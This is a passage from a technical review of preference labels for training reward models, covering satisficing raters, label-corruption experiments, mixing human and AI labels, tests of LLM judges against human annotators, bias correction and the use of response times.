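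The bonus can also vary between pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how much answers validate the user in three sets of preference data. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The human labels therefore somewhat favored agreement, but they didn't uniformly reward flattery.

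A reward model can also exaggerate a bias in its labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models trained on labels that favored structure and jargon often relied on these features more than people's preferences justified.

### What a satisficer's labels leave out

The satisficer in the earlier example errs only when both answers have a quality of at least 0.6. When the developer shuffles the order of the answers, the fitted gap between two such answers is zero. A reward model trained on these labels can therefore rank poor answers against each other and separate them from good ones, but it gives every good answer the same score.

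This limits what the developer gains by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If qualities are uniform between 0 and 1 and the reward model breaks ties at random, the average quality of the chosen answer is:

| Answers to choose from | Satisficer's labels | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

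Only 8% of the satisficer's labels are wrong, but the quality never rises above 0.80. Randomly flipping 8% of perfect labels would have preserved the right order everywhere.

In practice, the reward model will probably break ties systematically. If raters who don't compare two good answers lean even slightly toward the longer one, enough labels will teach the reward model to rank good answers by length. Even a tiny bonus for length can decide the ranking because there is no quality signal to outweigh it. As training improves the language model, more of its answers meet the raters' standard, so more of the reward depends on length.

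### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu tested how much label corruption a reward model can tolerate, using one model with 86 million parameters and another with 2 billion. Wu trained both on 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset after swapping some of the labels at random, then tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap, and swapping 32.6% halved the larger model's. Accuracy hardly changed at first. The figures below are for the smaller model.

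| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Pairs on which its choice differs from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Algebraically, random flips should shrink the gaps between rewards without changing their order, so accuracy should stay stable. Wu worries that developers wouldn't notice the damage because they usually monitor accuracy. But a halved gap does little harm by itself if the developer can adjust $\beta$.

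The last column is more troubling because it shows that at 10% corruption, the model's preference flipped on 11.3% of pairs. Accuracy barely changed because about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5.2% went from wrong to right. Some of these flips might have happened without the corruption, since two models trained on the same clean labels with different random seeds also disagree on some pairs. Their rate of disagreement would be a useful baseline.

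Algebraically, a small gap should halve when 25% of labels are swapped, and a larger gap should halve with fewer swaps (19% for a gap of 2.20). The smaller model's figure is therefore plausible. The larger model's 32.6% is too high to follow from the algebra alone, so it must partly reflect how the model learns or how Wu fitted the curve.

The original labels were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, from which Wu infers that 10–15% of labels were wrong. That estimate looks low, because if researchers and raters were equally accurate and erred independently, about 25% of the labels were wrong before Wu swapped any. Swapping 16.3% of them would then bring the total to about 33%.

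Wu also reports that the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, but these figures use different measures. The 0.16 is an ordinary correlation, which rose to 0.29 at 30% corruption and then fell to 0.15. The 0.39 is a rank correlation, which ignores how small the score gaps have become. It still suggests that the model may rely on length when labels carry no information.

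### Close pairs and clear pairs

In a further test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap by the size of each pair's score gap. The reward model worked largely as before when the swapped pairs had the largest gaps, but barely worked when they had the smallest. The smaller model disagreed with the clean model on 23% of pairs in the first case and 40% in the second.

If this result holds, it is a problem for labels from satisficers, whose errors tend to fall on closer pairs. In the worked example, the average difference in quality is 0.13 when both answers pass the standard and 0.33 overall. But Wu's test was much harsher than satisficing. It inverted every label on the closest 30% of pairs, whereas a satisficer gets half its labels right when both answers pass and judges close pairs of poor answers correctly.

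The result is also hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose raters choose the better answer 55% of the time on the closest 30% of pairs, 95% of the time on the clearest 30%, and 75% of the time on the rest. Overall, 75% of labels favor the better answer. Inverting the labels on the closest pairs lowers this only to 72%, because those labels were already nearly random. Inverting the labels on the clearest pairs lowers it to 48%. Inverting the clearest pairs should therefore do far more damage, which is the opposite of what Wu found.

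One possible explanation is that a small gap in a reward model's scores doesn't mean people would find the choice hard. The model may just be bad at scoring the pair, and inverted labels could then train it to prefer the wrong response. It is also worth checking that the analysis didn't swap the two groups. Until someone repeats the test, it is weak evidence that errors on close pairs are especially harmful.

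### From scores to chosen answers

Wu also tested whether reward models trained on corrupted labels select worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from samples of different sizes. The reward model trained on clean labels then scored the selected answers. By that measure, the clean model's selections beat random selection by 0.335 points, while those of a model trained with half the labels swapped were barely better than random. The corrupted model's own scores for its selections still rose as the samples got larger.

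Neither result is surprising. Swapping half the labels at random removes all their information about quality, and the highest of 64 scores will usually be higher than the highest of four, whatever the scores measure. Using the clean model as the judge also counts that model's biases as quality. If the original raters overrated long answers, a model that shared their bias would do well on this test.

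Large errors in preference data can escape notice. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went undetected for months until someone found it by manual inspection. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

### Which shifts cancel?

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, seem to show that even systematic errors can be nearly harmless. They trained a reward model on human labels with seven levels, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). The model learns cutoffs that convert the gap between two responses' scores into one of these levels. They then corrupted the labels by moving some up or down one level, or by replacing them with random levels. RM-Bench, like RewardBench, is a standard test of reward models.

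| Labels changed | RewardBench, shifted one level | RewardBench, random level | RM-Bench, shifted one level | RM-Bench, random level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 | 0.673 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 | 0.669 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.655 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 | 0.647 | 0.452 |

Shifting every label by one level made almost no difference. The model did slightly better on RewardBench with all its labels shifted than with none shifted, which suggests that differences of a few points are just variation between training runs.

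Afsharrad and colleagues call this "systematic shift noise", but each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the shifts cancel out over many labels. A shift also never reverses a preference, because a +1 can become a 0 or a +2 but not a −1. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about raters who are all biased in the same direction.

Whether a one-way shift cancels depends on what it follows.

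| Each label moves one level | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|
| Up or down at random | The shifts cancel, given enough labels |
| Toward the answer on the left | The shifts cancel if the developer shuffles the order |
| Toward a stronger preference for the answer the rater already favors | The learned cutoffs can absorb most of the shift |
| Toward the longer answer | The shifts don't cancel, and longer answers score higher |

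The cutoffs can't correct for length because they are the same for every pair. A shift that favors the longer answer raises the label in some pairs and lowers it in others, depending on which answer is longer. The model can fit this pattern only by changing the scores.

### When the assumed rater is wrong

Developers could try to avoid these problems by replacing the Bradley–Terry model with a more realistic model of the rater. Most of the theory on this comes from work on robots that infer what a person wants from their actions. These robots learn from actions instead of preference labels, but the problem is similar because they also have to guess how the person makes mistakes.

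A robot can do very badly if it treats a consistent bias as noise. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with different biases, such as shortsightedness and excessive optimism. A robot that treated them as merely noisy sometimes did worse than one that ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias was often enough, even without knowing its strength.

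The maximum error in the inferred reward depends on the assumptions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions are continuous, a tiny error in the model of the person can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. For any set of observed actions, the proof constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This person's behavior differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is very unlikely to happen by accident.

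They also give a condition that rules out such cases. The probability of each choice must vary smoothly with the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Among other things, if making chocolate more attractive has put someone off vanilla, making it more attractive still can't win them back to vanilla. The expected error then satisfies

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

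where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^*$ is the true one, and $c$ measures how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the reward. $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed behavior, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Halving $D$ halves the bound, so better models of people should lead to better rewards.

A bounded error can still change which answer wins. In the length example, the developer expects raters to choose A 60% of the time, but they choose it 45% of the time. The divergence is only 0.045. Over the relevant range of scores, $c$ is about 0.21, so the squared error can't exceed 0.42. The actual squared error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$, which is enough to put the worse answer ahead.

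In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied comparisons as well as actions. They gave each person a consistency level $b$, so that the probability of preferring $i$ to $j$ is $\sigma(b(r_i - r_j))$. Overestimating people's consistency did much more harm than underestimating it. When the true scores of two options differ by 1, a rater picks the worse one 27% of the time if $b = 1$ but only 0.7% of the time if $b = 5$, so a robot that assumes $b = 5$ will treat such a mistake as strong evidence against the true scores.

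Estimating $b$ from a few questions with known answers improved the results, even when people's errors were systematic. This can help developers who can't identify every bias, but it doesn't remove the bias. Ghosal and colleagues tested small grid worlds and a driving task, where a less certain robot can hedge, whereas a reward model ranking two answers still has to put one first.

For labels from a single source, a reward model can absorb $b$ by stretching or shrinking all its scores. This no longer works when a developer mixes human and AI labels. Suppose people choose the better answer 60% of the time, while an LLM judge chooses it only 10% of the time because the other answer is longer. In an equal mix of the two, the better answer is chosen 35% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.62 below the other answer. The judge's error outweighs people's preference for the better answer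 because the judge chooses more consistently.

### How a known bias can help

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a perfectly rational one, provided the robot knows the bias. In their driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, but one who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. With four possible preferences, the robot learned almost nothing from watching the farsighted driver, but got about half the information it needed to identify the right preference from watching the shortsighted one.

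A perfect rater always picks the better answer, whether the gap in reward is 0.1 or 3, so its preference labels show only which answer is better. A Bradley–Terry rater picks the better answer 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so its error rate also shows how large the gap is.

If a satisficer with a known standard changes its verdict when the two answers are swapped, both must have passed the standard. A perfect rater would never reveal whether two answers were both good or both bad. To learn this from a satisficer, the developer would have to record the order of the answers, show some pairs twice and know that the rater was satisficing.

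Identifying the bias is the hard part. Hong and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues' earlier conclusion that people's biases are difficult to learn from their behavior without prior knowledge. For example, a developer could add a separate length term to the Bradley–Terry model and drop it after training, but the labels alone don't show how much of that term is bias and how much is the value of the extra content. Pairs of answers that differ only in added padding could help separate the two.

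### Training on human and AI labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites work that Harrison Lee and colleagues first published in 2023, which found that training on AI labels could match training on human labels in summarization and dialogue at a much lower cost. In AlpacaFarm, by contrast, human labels produced the best model. Equal results on average don't mean equal errors, since two models can win equally often but fail on different prompts.

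Machine labels can also work better than the human labels they replace. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a small classifier, which takes a language model's internal activity as input, to label pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Four people then compared models trained on these labels with models trained on 50,000 original labels, making 250 comparisons for each result. The models trained on machine labels won under identity preference optimization (IPO) but lost under direct preference optimization (DPO). Both methods train the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. A classifier may smooth out some of the random errors in individual human labels, which would help explain the IPO result.

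Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, offer a simple way to think about the tradeoff. At each training step, the labels determine the direction in which the model changes. With $n$ human labels, which they treat as correct on average, the expected squared error in this direction is $\sigma^2/n$. With $N$ AI labels it is

$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N},$$

where $B$ is the error that the AI labels share, and $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ measure how much individual labels vary. More AI labels shrink only the second term. Even an unlimited supply is therefore worth no more than $\sigma^2/B^2$ human labels. If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $B = 0.1$, that is 100 human labels per step. This is the same kind of ceiling as the effective number of votes. If people share errors too, their labels have a bias term of their own.

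In one test, Frankel and colleagues kept the original labels for 5% of about 78,000 pairs and had another reward model label the rest. They compared training on the original labels alone, on all the labels pooled, and with their own method, which adjusts the weight of the AI labels during training.

| Source of AI labels | Agreement with original labels | Original labels only | Pooled | Adjusted weights |
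|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Untrained model | 50% | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Pooling helped when the AI labels agreed with the original ones at least 74% of the time and hurt when agreement was 66%. The break-even point will differ for other datasets because it depends on the number of human labels and on how systematic the AI errors are.

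The gains in the last column may not all come from better use of the AI labels. Labels from an untrained model contain no useful information about preferences, yet adding them with adjusted weights raised accuracy from 0.66 to 0.71. The method may help for some other reason, such as making training more stable.

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave AI raters a different known bias in each of three tasks. They trained models with DPO on a mixture of 20% target labels and 80% biased ones, and compared them with models trained only on target labels. They also tested a correction. They had the AI rater label the pairs that already had target labels, measured how much this changed the training loss, and subtracted the difference from the loss on the other pairs.

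| Task | Bias | Before training | Mixed labels | Mixed labels, corrected | Target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Favors the first answer in close calls | 50.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Favors longer answers | 49.9% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Favors answers its own model finds likely | 51.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

With position bias, the mixed labels produced 83% of the improvement in win rate that the target labels did, compared with 69% for length bias and 44% for a bias toward the rater's own style. This order fits the theory, because length and style are properties of the answer and position is not. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

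None of the target labels came directly from people. A sentiment model supplied them for the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other two tasks. The experiment therefore shows what happens when one AI rater is biased relative to another. Haiku also judged the results for the two tasks it labeled, which favors models trained on its labels. When GPT-6 Luna judged the summaries instead, the advantage of target labels over mixed ones fell from 9.8 points to 5.2, so about half of the apparent harm in that task may reflect Haiku's own preferences.

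Reward models already in use show some of the same problems. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested them on pairs where a person wrote the better story and a language model wrote the worse one. They did much worse on these pairs than on pairs of machine-written stories, which suggests that they favor machine-written text. One possible cause is that language models prefer text like their own. Training a story-writing model with such a reward model would push it away from the stories people liked better.

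Some developers now use people mainly to guide the AI raters. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people used language models and other tools to verify a set of labels, and language models then used those labels as a guide for labeling many more pairs. This could correct the AI raters' preference for machine-written stories if the people who verify the labels don't share it. It is less likely to correct a preference for long answers, which many of those people probably share.

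## How can one test whether an LLM rater may replace people?

Developers usually test an LLM rater by measuring how well its ratings agree with human ones. The result can depend almost entirely on which people supplied the human ratings. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had six Qwen 2.5 models rate 1,600 summaries from the SummEval dataset, in which 16 systems each summarized the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table gives the range of correlations across these four qualities.

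| Source of ratings | Correlation with the experts | Correlation with the crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest judge | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Smallest judge | 0.06 to 0.29 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| One member of the same panel | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| The other panel's average | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.07 |

The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so the judge's weakness doesn't explain the gap. Noise doesn't explain it either, because the average coherence ratings had a reliability of 0.83 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second panel of the same kind would probably have given similar averages.

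The expert and crowd panels seem to have responded to different things. Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries account for 18–34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is no more than chance. Narayanan suspects this is because the researchers collected the two sets of ratings differently. The experts rated everything twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round, which raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The crowdworkers rated once, anonymously, and their agreement was 0.49.

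The crowd's ratings may also have been attached to the wrong summaries of the same article. The raters would then still agree with one another, but their ratings would have almost nothing to do with the system, the summary's length or the experts' opinion. The data look much like this. About two-thirds of the variation in the crowd's average ratings is consistent across the five raters but unrelated to the article or the system. Narayanan checked the data by recalculating the agreement within each panel, which wouldn't reveal such a mix-up.

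If the gap is real, "agreement with humans" means little unless the developer says which humans. A company forecasting what ordinary readers will like needs ratings from ordinary readers, even if experts disagree. A company that wants accurate summaries has more reason to trust experts, although Narayanan stresses that the data don't show that either panel is right. Few datasets allow a comparison between groups of raters. Of the 13 that Narayanan examined, only SummEval supports the full comparison item by item. Two chatbot safety datasets also separate ratings by group, but all their answers come from a single model, so they can't be used to test whether each group distinguishes between systems. HelpSteer3, the human preference data behind NVIDIA's judge, includes only the three most similar of up to five ratings, which makes its raters look more consistent than they were.

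### The alternative annotator test

A developer also can't tell from a correlation of 0.55 whether the judge is good enough, because people don't agree perfectly with one another either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the LLM with individual people. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Set aside one person's labels.
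2. For each item, measure how well the LLM's label matches the remaining people's labels, and do the same for the person set aside. Whichever matches better wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the share of items won by the LLM, $\rho_{\text{LLM}}$, and by the person, $\rho_{\text{person}}$. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho_{\text{LLM}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$.
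4. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of the LLM. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the people are crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. An LLM can therefore win 15 percentage points fewer items than an expert and still pass. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

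On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed the test with at least one prompt. None of the models passed with a plain prompt on MT-Bench, the dataset most like preference labeling, in which experts compared conversations with two chatbots.

The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is unusual in preference data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. Their test draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the LLM's label. It measures agreement within the all-human panel, $R_h$, and within the mixed panel, $R_m$, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It repeats this several hundred times with new samples, and the LLM passes if

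$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

is above zero in at least about 95% of them. The last term is the allowance, which lets disagreement rise by up to a tenth. If people's agreement is 0.6, the mixed panel's can fall to 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard step-by-step prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). That rose to 95 (47%) when passing with any of up to five prompting methods was enough, though extra attempts also give a poor rater more chances to pass by luck. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasion.

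The test result means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, an LLM that gave random labels never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but passed in 62–92% of runs when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. In their datasets, human agreement was 0.28 for preferences between chatbot answers, but only 0.01 to 0.12 for preferences between generated images, videos or voices.

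Whether a model passes also depends on which people it would replace. On a dataset about chatbot safety, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. When they ran the test separately in 13 demographic groups, three of the four models failed among Latinx raters.

Passing either test is evidence that one LLM label is about as good as one more label from the same group of people. It doesn't show that a developer can replace the whole group, because five labels from the same LLM may all repeat the same mistake. Calderon and colleagues write that researchers can rely on an LLM's labels once the LLM passes, which seems too strong for a developer who plans to use it to label a million pairs.

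### Same error rate, different pairs

Whether these tests can detect a rater that errs as often as people but on different pairs depends on how much people agree on the pairs it gets wrong. The satisficers in the earlier example get 8% of labels wrong, all on the 16% of pairs in which both answers are good. Suppose the developer shuffles the order of the answers separately for each person.

Two hypothetical LLM raters also err on 8% of pairs. The length-biased rater always picks the longer answer when both are good, which is wrong for half of those pairs, and makes no other mistakes. The blundering rater judges pairs of good answers perfectly but picks the wrong answer on a different 8% of pairs, where every person picks the right one.

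The length-biased rater easily passes the older test. When both answers are good, people choose between them at random, so a rater that always picks the longer one matches their labels as often as another person would. It would also pass the newer test, given enough pairs. But a reward model trained on its labels, unlike one trained on people's labels, would learn to rank good answers by length.

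The blundering rater wins a share of items 8 percentage points lower than a person does. It would usually pass the older test with 100 pairs and the allowance for experts. With the allowance for crowdworkers, it would need about 1,000 pairs to have a good chance of passing. It would fail the newer test because agreement would drop from 0.84 to 0.73, and the test allows a drop of only 0.016.

The newer test is therefore quite good at detecting errors on pairs where people agree, but neither test is good at detecting a consistent bias on pairs where people are split. Neither can detect mistakes that the LLM shares with most people, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between fixed options, a rater that always gives the majority's label gets the best possible score on their measure.

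This can penalize a rater for being right. In the earlier example of a shared mistake, most people wrongly chose the longer answer in 20 of 100 pairs. A rater that always chose the better answer would lower agreement by 0.043, just over the allowance of 0.042, so it would almost certainly fail the newer test. One that always copied the majority would be wrong on 20% of pairs but would raise agreement by 0.117 and pass. Both would pass the older test because its allowance is larger.

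Omar and colleagues simulated a milder version, in which people who erred on an item tended to choose the same wrong label. LLMs that were more accurate than people passed 91% of the time when they didn't share this tendency, compared with 100% when they did.

Being too consistent is also a fault in simulated people. Adding the LLM increased agreement in 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test that fails an LLM if it changes agreement too much in either direction. This version would catch some simulations that are more uniform than real people, but not the length-biased rater, which leaves agreement unchanged.

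### Checks on the error profile

A few simple checks can separate the raters in this example.

| | People who stop early | Length-biased rater | Blundering rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Correlation of its errors with one person's | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Verdicts that change when the answers trade places | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Wins for the longer answer when both are good | 50% | 100% | 50% |

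The first two rows need labels from a source other than the raters, such as checkable facts or experts with plenty of time. For the last two, no one has to know which answer is better, but someone has to decide which pairs contain two good answers.

*Reversed order.* The people and the LLM should see the same pairs in both orders, with a delay between the two viewings for the people. Small effects take many labels to detect. The order effect in the telephone surveys shifted choices 1.1 percentage points from an even split. About 8,300 labels are needed for a shift of that size to be two standard errors from zero, but only about 500 for the median LLM judge's shift of 4.5 points on MT-Bench.

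Satisficing is much easier to detect on pairs in which both answers are good. If the whole 1.1-point shift came from 16% of pairs, the shift on those pairs would be almost 7 points, and about 210 labels would be enough to detect it. The check should also include pairs of poor answers with similar differences in quality, to tell satisficing from ordinary Bradley–Terry noise.

Repeating items tests whether a rater answers consistently. The near-repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms gave a rough version of this check for people, but exact repeats, with the same conversation and the same two answers, would be better. The check is less useful for LLM judges because they can be consistently biased.

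Rewording a prompt shows how much an LLM's verdict depends on something irrelevant, roughly as repeating a question does for a person. Narayanan proposes writing three versions of the instructions for each quality. Testing them might explain why the 3-billion-parameter judge did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter one on three of the four qualities. Narayanan also recommends giving the judge the same instructions as the human raters. Otherwise, the judge and the raters may disagree because they are answering different questions.

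A developer comparing an LLM with people needs to run all these checks on both. Hardly anyone has run them on human preference labels, so there is often no human figure to compare with the LLM's.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

If an LLM rater fails these checks, a developer can still use its labels and try to subtract the bias. Suppose the rater picks the longer answer in 71% of 10,000 pairs. People and the rater both label another 500 pairs, and the rater picks the longer answer in 70% of them while people pick it in 56%. The rater's estimated bias is 14 points, and subtracting this from 71% gives a corrected figure of 57% for the large set.

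Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the training loss. Let $\ell(\hat Z_i)$ be the loss on pair $i$ with the AI label and $\ell(Z_i)$ the loss with the human label. With $N$ pairs that only the AI has labeled and $n$ pairs that both have labeled, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI only}} \ell(\hat Z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat Z_i) - \ell(Z_i)\big].$$

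The weights $w_i$ are needed when different models wrote the answers in the two sets. For each answer in a pair, one divides the probability that the first set's model would write it by the probability that the second set's model would. The weight is the product of the two ratios. If both answers are ten times as likely under the first model, the pair gets a weight of 100, so a few pairs can dominate the correction. Public datasets often mix answers from many models without giving these probabilities, and the developer then has to estimate them. The method also assumes that the prompts in both sets come from the same distribution.

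Removing the bias can make the result noisier. In the example, with the 500 human labels alone, the estimated share of people who prefer the longer answer has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the judge disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.95 points, equivalent to having roughly 650 human labels. If it disagrees on 30%, the standard error rises to 2.4 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the AI labels. People disagree with one another at about this rate on chatbot answers, so even a very good judge might not help much unless the developer gives its labels less weight.

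Xia and colleagues say that their methods approach the results of training on clean labels alone, but in the three tasks described earlier, the correction closed only part of the gap in win rate: 54% when the AI rater had a position bias, 36% when it favored its own style and 29% when it favored length. They also offer a second method, which estimates how often people would prefer one model's answers to another's without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that, under certain conditions, this estimate is as precise as the data allow when comparing two fixed models.

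The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. If 40% of hurried readers choose the answer with the wrong dose and the AI judge never does, the method will treat the judge's accuracy as a bias and shift the result toward the readers' mistakes. If people stop reading early and the answers are in random order, their labels only make the correction noisier, but if they share a preference for long answers, that preference remains in the corrected result.

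Developers may be able to collect better labels for this purpose because they need fewer of them. Labeling 10,000 pairs at three minutes each takes 500 hours. Labeling 500 pairs at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours and gives raters time to read both answers and check some of the claims. Developers should still check these labels for order effects before treating them as correct.

### Using response times

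Another repair aims to get more information from each human choice by using the time it took. In the drift-diffusion model, people choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Decision times are most useful when almost everyone makes the same choice. With thresholds at 1 and −1, people choose the better answer 99.8% of the time if the gap in value is 3 and 99.97% of the time if it is 4. It would take thousands of labels to tell these rates apart, but the average decision times, 0.33 and 0.25, are easier to distinguish.

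Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the fact that, with these thresholds, the gap in value between two answers is

$$r = \frac{E[Y]}{E[T]},$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the person chooses the first answer and −1 otherwise, and $T$ is the decision time. Since the average time for each pair has to be estimated, they designed a training loss in which small errors in this estimate have only a second-order effect on the reward model. In their experiments, it learned rewards more accurately than training on choices alone.

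However, Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the response times, including those for a dataset of real image preferences, where an existing reward model supplied the true values. The experiments therefore show that the method works if people follow the drift-diffusion model, but they don't test whether people follow it.

The method also assumes that everyone has the same preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A by 1 and 40% prefer B by 2. B is better by 0.2 on average, but A wins 54% of the choices because more people prefer it. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives A a lead of 0.11, so the formula still wrongly ranks A first.

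Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this problem by weighting each choice according to its response time. With thresholds at 1 and −1, a choice made after 0.25 units of time gets a weight of 3, one made after 0.5 units gets about 1, and one made after 1 unit gets 0.16. They prove that the weighted average equals the population's average preference in expectation, even if each person makes only one choice. When the threshold is unknown, they estimate it from the response times, and the result still converges to the right value as the data grow.

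The test used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Two methods estimated the relative importance of money and delay from anonymous samples, one using choices and response times and the other using choices alone. With 5,000 choices, the direction of the estimate was about 3.6 degrees from the target with response times and about 6.5 degrees without them. This supports using response times, although the estimate from choices alone was already close.

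Comparing two chatbot answers takes much more reading than choosing between two sums of money. At 250 words a minute, reading both answers in an average Arena vote takes about 84 seconds, and someone who reads 10% faster will finish about 8 seconds sooner for reasons unrelated to preference. Sawarni and colleagues note that reading time may depend on the text and show that small errors in estimating it have little effect on their method, but differences between readers may not be small. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone uses the same threshold, so a cautious person with a strong preference can look like a quick person with a weak one.

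Satisficing is a more serious problem because raters may choose quickly when they have read less, even if their preference is weak. In the worked example, the fastest 40% of labels came from raters who had read only one answer. The weighting would treat these labels as the strongest preferences and give them the most influence. If raters in a hurry also choose whichever answer looks longer or neater at a glance, weighting by response time would make that bias worse.

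Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets don't record response times, and recommend collecting them because it costs almost nothing. A single time for each label wouldn't show whether a rater chose quickly because of a strong preference or because they left an answer unread. The labeling page could instead show one answer at a time and record how long each stays open, so the developer could at least discard labels from raters who never opened the second answer.
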